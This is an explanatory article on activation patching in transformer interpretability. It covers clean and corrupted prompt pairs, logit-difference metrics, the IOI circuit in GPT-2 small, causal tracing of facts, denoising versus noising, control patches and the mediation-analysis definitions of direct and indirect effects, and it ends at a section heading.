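# Activation patching and paired sequential patching as causal tools in mechanistic interpretability

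## Clean runs, corrupted runs and the parts of a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In activation patching, one of its standard experiments, a researcher runs a network on one input, replaces an internal value with the value that the same part of the network had on a different input, and measures how the output changes. Patching both an earlier and a later part can help show whether the earlier one affects the output through the later one. The meaning of these measurements depends on how the network is wired and which two inputs the researcher picked.

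### The forward pass as a graph

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. One trip from tokens to logits is a forward pass:

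1. The model looks up a vector for each token and adds a vector for its position. This sum, the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream at that token position.
2. In each layer, several attention heads read the stream. A head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, collects information from the positions with high weights (the usual phrase is that it "attends" to them), and adds the result to the stream at the current position.
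3. An MLP layer, a small feedforward network, reads the stream at each position separately and adds its own output.
4. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the middle two steps as one line:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

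Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Expanding the equation layer by layer shows that the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, which is how *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it. The paper also shows that the heads within a layer operate independently and that their outputs add up, so it makes sense to treat a single head as a component and replace its output while leaving the layer's other heads unchanged.

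An attention head computes a query, keys and values from the residual stream. The query comes from the current position and the keys from the positions the head might attend to, and together they set the attention weights. Given those weights, the values determine what the head copies. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing where it attends or what it copies.

This makes a forward pass a graph. Each component is a node, and an edge runs from one component to another wherever the second reads something the first has written. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that this computation graph is by definition the full causal graph of the model. Researchers therefore don't need to account for hidden causes, as they would in most sciences. But the graph is very dense, because the shared sum connects every component to all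 the later ones that can read its position.

Suppose a model had only two components, $u$ and then $v$, and an embedding $e$. Its final stream would be

$$e + u(e) + v\big(e + u(e)\big)$$

Overwriting the output of $u$ changes the second term directly. It also changes the third, since $v$ reads a sum that includes $u$'s output. But $e$ still reaches both $v$ and the end of the network. Overwriting $v$ leaves $u$'s own contribution in place. Information in a transformer can always pass around any one head or MLP layer, whereas in a plain chain, blocking one component would cut off information from all the earlier ones.

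The number of paths through a transformer grows quickly with its depth. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with an attention step and an MLP step. A path from embedding to logits can go through or skip each of these 24 steps, which gives $2^{24}$ paths, about 16.8 million, without treating the 144 heads or the token positions separately. So if patching a component has almost no effect, the same information may have reached the output by another path. Replacing the whole residual stream at one layer and position overwrites everything the model has accumulated there, but later heads can still move information from other positions.

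The vectors in the shared sum add exactly, but their effects on the logits need not add, because each later component rescales the stream before reading it and then computes a nonlinear function of it. A component can also subtract from the sum. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove what earlier layers have written.

### Why looking is not enough

For years, the common way to study a model's activations was to train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the grammatical number of the subject, from the model's internal values. If it succeeds, the information is present in those values, but the model may not use it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) objected that a probe yields only a correlation between a representation and a property, with no link to the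 model's predictions.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand, which takes three numbers and has three internal units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds a copy of the last number. The output is the second unit's value. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read the partial sum from the first unit on every input. But if we overwrite that unit with 9, its value from the input (4, 5, 6), the output is still 6. If we instead overwrite the second unit with 15, its value from the same input, the output becomes 15. The replacements show that the output depends on the second unit and not the first, which probing alone could not show.

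Replacing a value is an intervention in the causal inference sense, because the experimenter sets a variable to something it would not otherwise have been and lets the change affect everything downstream. Vig and colleagues note that neural networks avoid a problem with experiments on people, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same moment. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights twice with exactly one value changed, and the difference between the outputs is the effect of that change on that prompt. General claims still require averaging over many prompts.

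### The prompt pair and the logit difference

The experimenter still has to choose a replacement value. Zero is an obvious choice but a rather poor one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zeroing out components gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. A second problem is that an activation carries several kinds of information at once. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the activations for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" reflect that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component disturbs whichever of these it carried, while copying in its value from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and leaves the rest about as it was.

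Activation patching uses a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version that does not. Running the model on each prompt gives the clean run and the corrupted run, and patching copies activations from one run into the other.

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. In the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object; "John" is the subject and occurs twice. One way to corrupt the prompt is to change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Another is to use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and nothing in the prompt favors "Mary" or "John". Wang and colleagues used this second kind. The choice matters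 because patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A component that detects that a name should come next behaves the same way in all of these prompts, so patching between them won't reveal it. The prompts also have to match token for token, which is why Wang and colleagues used names that are a single token each.

To score a run, researchers usually take the logit difference. In the example it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

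$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The names stay fixed across runs, so the logit difference is positive on the clean prompt and should turn negative if the corruption swaps the answer. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. It gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but a mean probability of only 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares the two names regardless of how likely the model is to predict a name at all.

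Comparing only the two names also makes the model look better than other measures do. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which also tested GPT-2 small on IOI, scored each completion as right or wrong and reported 79.7% accuracy. This figure is probably lower because "Mary" can score higher than "John" but lower than some third token.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that do this task and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry the behaviour. The numbers below give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

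- Duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) act at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) copy information about the first "John" onto the token right after it, "went".
- Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) act at the second "John", attend to "went", and also signal the repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) bring that signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John".
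- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) act at the end of the prompt, attend mostly to "Mary", and raise the logit of that name.
- Backup name mover heads (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9) contribute little in a normal run and take over when someone disables the name movers.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to, and so work against the right answer.

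Together, the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The duplicate token and induction heads are in earlier layers than the S-inhibition heads, which come before the name movers, so an early head can affect the answer through a later one. This makes the circuit a convenient place to test patching two components at once.

The signal from the S-inhibition heads has two parts: which name to avoid and where that name stands in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the outputs of these four heads from altered sentences. With both parts intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Inverting only the name part reduced it to 1.77, while inverting only the position part reduced it to −0.99, so position has the larger effect. Inverting both gave −3.16, meaning the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

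Another test supports the claim that repetition is the cue. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

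However, heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 fit their classes only loosely. The circuit also contains no MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues confined it to attention heads. But the MLPs matter, since replacing the outputs of all of them after the first layer with average values lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads give a well-tested account of how GPT-2 small moves names around, but they only partly explain how it does the task.

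### One operation under several names

The idea behind patching goes back at least to Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which defined, for nonlinear systems, how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may give patients headaches, which lead them to take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. Vig and colleagues applied this mediation analysis to language models in 2020, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and prompt pairs such as "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts swapped internal vectors between inputs in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed this into a general method, the interchange intervention.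 If some location in an adding network holds the sum of the first two numbers, for example, then moving its value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) must produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", then restored one clean value at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". Wang and colleagues, in a 2023 ICLR paper, used activation patching on the IOI circuit and added a variant, path patching, that confines the change to chosen connections.

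Activation patching, interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation are names for nearly the same operation. They differ in where the replacement value comes from, which run receives it, and what question the experimenter is asking. Heimersheim and Nanda treat them as labels for one technique, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a single formal language for most of them. "Causal tracing" is the most likely to mislead, because some researchers mean only the version with noise and others mean any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the term, and wrote in 2024 that the noise version had become uncommon. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, following the method of Meng and colleagues on a newer kind of language model.

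## Patching one component: from three model runs to one number

Activation patching runs the model three times. Zhang and Nanda (2023) illustrate these runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should continue with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", which should continue with "Rome".

1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of each component under study.
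2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric, such as the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with its stored clean value. Let the rest of the model run as usual and record the metric again.

The third run is identical to the second up to the patch. After the patch, every component that reads the patched value recomputes its output, and so does every component that reads those outputs. The result therefore measures the combined effect along all paths from the patched component to the logits.

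The patch effect of a component $u$ is the change in the metric $m$:

$$E_u = m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Researchers often divide it by the gap between the two unpatched runs, which gives the normalised recovery:

$$R_u = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the metric, and 1 means it restored the metric to its clean value. The score is negative if the patch moves the metric further from the clean value, and greater than 1 if the patch moves the metric past it.

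Here is an example with invented logits. The clean prompt is the IOI sentence from the last section, and the corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John".

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.0 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 13.4 | 16.9 | −3.5 |
| Patched | 14.3 | 16.4 | −2.1 |

The patch effect is −2.1 − (−3.5) = 1.4 logits. Dividing this by the gap of 7.0 between the clean and corrupted runs gives a normalised recovery of 0.2. The patch raises the "Mary" logit by 0.9 and lowers the "John" logit by 0.5, but the "John" logit is still higher.

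The two logits are worth checking separately. If a patch broke the model so that both names scored 15, the logit difference would be 0 and the recovery 0.5, although the patch had restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, any indiscriminate damage looks like progress towards the right one.

### From one number to a heatmap

A researcher repeats the third run for each component to find out which ones matter. Patching each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn gives a 12 by 12 grid of scores, with one row per layer and one column per head. Patching the residual stream gives a grid of scores by layer and token position. Colouring each cell by its score turns either grid into a heatmap.

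Some cells of a residual stream heatmap are predictable. In the example above, the prompts differ only at the second name "John", so restoring the stream there before the first layer recreates the clean run exactly and scores 1. Restoring any other position at that depth scores 0. After the last layer, the final position scores 1 because the model reads the next-token logits from there. The layers in between are informative because they show where the high scores move from one position to the other. In GPT-2 small this should happen around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads carry the signal about the repeated name to the end of the prompt.

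Averaging a heatmap over many prompts requires token positions that correspond across prompts. Subjects vary in length, so Meng and colleagues grouped tokens by role, such as the last token of the subject. The choice of prompt pair also determines what information the heatmap traces. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, pairs "The number of a's in apple is" with the same question about "ada" to trace the word, and separately with a question about the p's in "apple" to trace the letter. The correct count changes in both cases.

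A sweep over layers alone gives a line plot. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) patched clean activations into runs on mathematics problems with typos. In the 48-layer model Qwen2.5-14B, recovery peaked at 82.1% at layer 23 and was lowest, at 26.2%, in the last layer.

### When the denominator is close to zero

Normalising makes prompts comparable, but it fails when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same result. Suppose the logit difference is 0.6 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. A patch that raises the corrupted run's logit difference by 0.2 scores 2.0, and one that lowers it by 0.2 scores −2.0. With the gap of 7.0 from the earlier example, the same increase would score 0.03. In an average of such ratios, one bad prompt pair can outweigh dozens of good ones. Dividing the average effect by the average gap reduces the problem, but doesn't help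 if the corruption is too weak on most prompts.

Meng and colleagues ran into the weak-corruption problem when they cut the standard deviation of their noise to a third of its usual size. The noise then barely worsened the model's predictions, and the effects of single components became hard to detect.

Zhang and Nanda found a related problem in an older metric for arithmetic tasks. The metric divides the gain in the original answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. When the corrupted question uses different numbers, the original answer has almost no probability in that run. Dividing by this tiny value produced an extremely sharp peak in the layer plot.

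If the gap between the unpatched runs is zero, the score is undefined. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which patches transformers that make predictions from tables of data, includes a corruption that leaves the later blocks of one model unaffected. It gives their recovery as 1.00 "by definition", but leaving those cells blank would have been clearer because there was nothing to recover. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) handles this better by computing its normalised score only where the gap exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

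### Denoising and noising

The patches so far have copied clean values into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. A researcher can also copy a corrupted value into the clean run, which is called noising. In noising, the patch effect is the patched metric minus the clean one, usually a negative number, and the normalised version is the share of the gap that the patch removes. Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the rest of the input is corrupted, while noising tests whether that value is necessary when the rest is intact.

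These two tests can disagree completely, even though one looks like the reverse of the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two logic gates. Let components $A$ and $B$ each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let the behaviour depend on both through a gate. The table adds a third case, where the output is $A + B$.

| Output | Clean run | Corrupted run | Denoise $A$ only | Noise $A$ only |
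|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0, full effect |
| $A$ OR $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1, full effect | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect |
| $A$ + $B$ | 2 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1, half the gap | 0 + 1 = 1, half the gap |

Denoising one input of an AND gate doesn't change the output because the other input is still corrupted, and noising one input of an OR gate doesn't change it because the other input is still clean. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in circuits made of AND gates, OR gates and sums, noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, denoising does the reverse, and both recover sums. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) builds on this result by constructing a separate circuit from each kind of patch to tell the gates apart.

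So a null result from one direction is weak evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says that if a clean activation doesn't change the corrupted run's output, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The AND gate is a counterexample, since half of the relevant information is in $A$. Averaging the two directions doesn't solve the problem. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches each pair both ways and reports the mean recovery. All three rows of the table would score 0.5 on that measure.

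The gates also show that a component's score can depend on the state of other components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that activation patching estimates what causal mediation analysis calls a natural indirect effect, and that this includes interactions with other components as well as the effect through the patched component itself.

A made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how noising and denoising give different results when components act in sequence. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising identifies every part of the circuit (the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron), while denoising identifies only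 the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing, whereas the neuron's clean value already contains the result of everything before it. A successful denoising patch therefore doesn't show that the patched component computes the whole result, since it may only pass on what earlier components computed.

The tests differ most when the corrupted prompt doesn't trigger the behaviour at all, as when it uses three unrelated names in the IOI task. If the corrupted prompt is another valid IOI sentence with the answer swapped, the model runs the same circuit on both prompts, so the choice of which one to call "clean" is partly arbitrary.

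### Causal tracing of facts

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is the best-known denoising experiment. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one clean residual stream vector at a time. The strongest effects near the end of the prompt were expected, since the model is about to answer there. The effects also peaked in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the layer 15 vector at that token raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the drop caused by the noise.

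To find out what produced this early peak, Meng and colleagues patched the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They also restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring it at the lowest layers then no longer helped, though restoring it at higher layers still did. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

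The average hides some exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" and not the last word of the name.

The experiment used Gaussian noise as the corruption, probability as the metric, and windows of ten layers. Zhang and Nanda varied all three. They worked mostly on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and IOI in GPT-2 small, and also tested arithmetic, Python documentation and a task about years. They used denoising throughout, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

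### Gaussian noise or token replacement

Instead of adding noise, researchers can swap the key tokens for similar ones, such as one landmark for another. Zhang and Nanda call this symmetric token replacement. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers, and patched windows of MLP layers at the last subject token. GPT-2 XL showed the familiar peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly vanished with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

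Meng and colleagues had checked that their result held with other kinds of noise and with noise on an extra token. All these checks used noise, so none could have revealed the difference.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate, however. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, by up to a factor of four, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. On the task about years, where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, token replacement found heads that earlier studies had also found, while noise found a scattered set that overlapped little with them. In a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, both methods ranked the same two heads highest, but noise again tended to add others.

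Zhang and Nanda patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads over 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They also varied which names they corrupted. The table lists the heads whose clean values raised or lowered the score for "Mary".

| Corrupted names | Corruption | Metric | Heads that raise it | Heads that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
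| Second "John" | Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Replacement | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
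| First "John" and "Mary" | Replacement | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

The choice of which tokens to corrupt makes the largest difference. Corrupting the second "John" finds three of the four S-inhibition heads but at most one of the three name movers, even though the name movers write the answer. Corrupting the other two names finds all the name movers in most rows but no S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda argue that corrupting the second "John" traces the position and identity of the repeated name, while corrupting the other two names traces the values of the two names. Every head in the table belongs to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but all eight experiments together find only 11 of its 26 heads. Finding the rest took path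 patching and a lot of manual inspection.

The entry for head 0.10 has the wrong sign. The head helps with the task by signalling that "John" is a repeat, but it appears to hurt when the corruption is noise and the metric is probability. It reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears.

Noise disrupted the name movers in a similar way. On clean prompts they gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern but switched the names. Under noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' outputs brought the logit difference fully back under token replacement (a normalised recovery of 1.04) but less than halfway back under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend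 token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist.

Many researchers have followed this advice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that turn data into formulas, cites Zhang and Nanda as a reason to avoid zeros and noise. It instead replaces activations with averages or with values from related inputs.

### Probability or logit difference

The bottom half of the table also shows that probability, used as a metric, misses both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, with either corruption. This happens because a probability can't fall below zero, so if the corruption has already brought it close to zero, no patch can lower it much further. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer kept a probability of 0.03. The detection threshold for negative heads was −0.027, so patching a head had to remove nearly all the remaining probability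 for the head to be detected. Head 11.10 fell short at −0.022. With three unrelated names, the original answer had a probability of only 0.0005, so neither head could be detected. The logit difference can fall below zero, and it detected both heads.

Probability also distorts positive effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4. This raises a token that starts at 0.2% to 1.5%, and one that starts at 30% to 76%, even though the component has done the same thing in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda consider logit differences the more natural unit because components add vectors to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear readout of that stream.

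The choice of metric also affects the claim about facts. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of patching MLPs at the last subject token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last subject token had the smaller total effect when they used noise and measured the logit difference.

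The logit difference depends on choosing a suitable wrong answer, and it ignores changes to all other tokens. KL divergence avoids both problems by measuring how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is a poor guide when searching for components, because a head that contributes a lot may still not change any of the model's answers. It's more reasonable for testing a finished circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, also prefers the logit difference to the probability of one token. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics anyway, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run.

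### Single layers or windows

A window patch restores several neighbouring layers in one run and plots the result at the middle of the window. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses five-layer windows by default, so its score for MLP layer 10 comes from restoring layers 8 to 12 together. Meng and colleagues' MLP peak "at layer 17" came from a ten-layer window covering layers 13 to 22.

To test whether such a peak is just the sum of single-layer effects, Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL alone, added up the effects within each window, and compared the total with the effect of patching the whole window at once. In the original set-up, which used noise corruption and the probability metric, patching the whole window gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for windows of five and 1.59 times for windows of ten. Patching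 single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

They suggest that the gap arises because restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, and because several layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. In the extreme case, the AND gate, each single patch scores 0, so the sum is 0, but the joint patch scores 1. Part of the gap could also come from probability, which rises faster than the logits in the middle of its range. Whatever the cause, a window score applies to the whole window, not to its central layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

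The evidence for a compact store of facts in the middle MLP layers is therefore weaker than it looked in 2022. The sharp peak appeared only with noise corruption and grew as the patching window widened, and the special role of the last subject token depended partly on the metric. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) presents the newer view.

### Control patches

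A large patch effect can come from a programming error, the size of the change, or information other than the kind the researcher is studying. Studies from 2026 use control patches to rule out these causes.

The simplest control replaces an activation with its own recorded value, which should change nothing. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, two of five models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, failed this check, and the study treats their patching results as corrupted. *RouteVerify* (2026) uses the same check and notes that passing it shows that the code works, but not whether the component matters.

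*RouteVerify* also patches in activations from an unrelated problem, and separately adds a random vector as large as the difference between the two original activations. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which studies how a model represents demographic identity, shuffles the 128 numbers in a head's donor vector. This keeps the vector's length and its individual values but destroys the information they encode. If the shuffled vector has the same effect as the real one, that information didn't cause the effect.

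Donors with unrelated tokens can also reveal what a component carries. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models patterns of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeats the first, and asked them to complete a new one. With one example in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B was right 16.5% of the time. Copying in the outputs of a group of heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 70.5%. When the ten examples followed the same rule but shared no tokens with the target prompt, accuracy still reached 54.0%, so about 69% of the gain came from something more general than the specific tokens. Wessel did not compute this percentage for a case in Qwen 3-4B because the original patch had gained only 7 points, too few for the ratio to mean much.

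Wessel also patched the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. In Gemma this gave 9.0%, below the unpatched score. In Llama 3.1-8B it gave 66.5%, up from 59.5%, so a small part of that model's gain may not be specific to the circuit.

A random control with the same number of heads isn't always enough, because some heads write much larger vectors than others. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests heads that it links to both lying and sycophancy. Zeroing 24 of them in Mistral-7B shifted the logit difference by 0.45, while zeroing the same number of random heads shifted it by 0.01. But random heads with equally large output weights shifted it by 0.31. The result held up better in Gemma-2-2B, at 3.91 against 0.61.

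A control can overturn the conclusion drawn from a patch. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined a head in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Zeroing a set of five heads that included this one damaged the answers, and restoring this head's clean output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying something about the prompt in general. Without the control, the 1.209 rise would have looked like evidence that the head tells the model to add.

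## What the single number estimates: indirect effects and interactions

Denoising and noising can give the same head very different scores, even when the code works and the controls pass. Causal mediation analysis explains why by splitting the effect of a cause into parts that reach the outcome by different routes. A mediator is a variable along one of those routes. In a patching experiment, the change of prompt is the cause, the logit difference is the outcome, and the patched component is the mediator.

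### Direct and indirect effects of a drug

A medical example from Pearl makes the definitions easier to follow. A drug leads patients to take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works.

Let $x$ mean that a patient gets the drug and $x'$ that the patient doesn't. $M(x)$ is the amount of aspirin the patient takes with the drug, and $M(x')$ is the amount without it. $Y$ is the patient's improvement. $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the improvement of a patient who gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. This is a nested counterfactual because one hypothetical contains another (the aspirin intake without the drug). When nobody interferes with the aspirin, $Y(x)$ equals $Y(x, M(x))$.

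Two treatments and two aspirin levels make four outcomes. Here they are with invented scores:

| | Aspirin as without the drug | Aspirin as with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | $Y(x', M(x')) = 0$ | $Y(x', M(x)) = 1$ |
| Drug | $Y(x, M(x')) = 4$ | $Y(x, M(x)) = 8$ |

The total effect of the drug is 8 points. The pure direct effect, which is the effect of the drug when aspirin stays at its no-drug level, is 4. The pure indirect effect, which is the effect of the extra aspirin on a patient who gets no drug, is 1. These add up to 5. The other 3 points come from the interaction, because the extra aspirin has an effect of 1 point without the drug and 4 points with it.

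So there are two reasonable answers to how much of the drug's effect goes through aspirin. Both compare two aspirin levels under the same treatment, and they differ only in which treatment that is.

A total effect can come entirely from an interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. The direct effect is zero because the drug can't fight the disease without the activated proteins, and the indirect effect is zero because the proteins can't fight it without the drug. The patient still gets better because the drug and the proteins act together.

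*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the two mixed outcomes, $Y(x, M(x'))$ and $Y(x', M(x))$, "cross-world" because each combines what happens with the drug and without it. Doctors can't observe these outcomes, but in a neural network each one is the output of a patched run.

### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

The literature uses the name "natural indirect effect" for both answers. Pearl holds the treatment at its reference value (no drug), which gives 1 in the example. *A First Course in Causal Inference* holds the treatment at "on", which gives 4, and notes that the other definition is equally possible. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's 2013 decomposition of a total effect also follows the second usage. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by calling the first quantity the pure natural indirect effect and the second the total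 natural indirect effect.

Interpretability papers also use these terms inconsistently. Vig and colleagues (2020) follow Pearl's use of "natural indirect effect" (NIE), while Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity the "pure indirect effect" (PIE) and use NIE for the other indirect effect. The general formula in Mueller and colleagues' survey fits either quantity because it changes the mediator while keeping the model's original input, but doesn't specify which of the two prompts is the original.

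### The same four outcomes for an attention head

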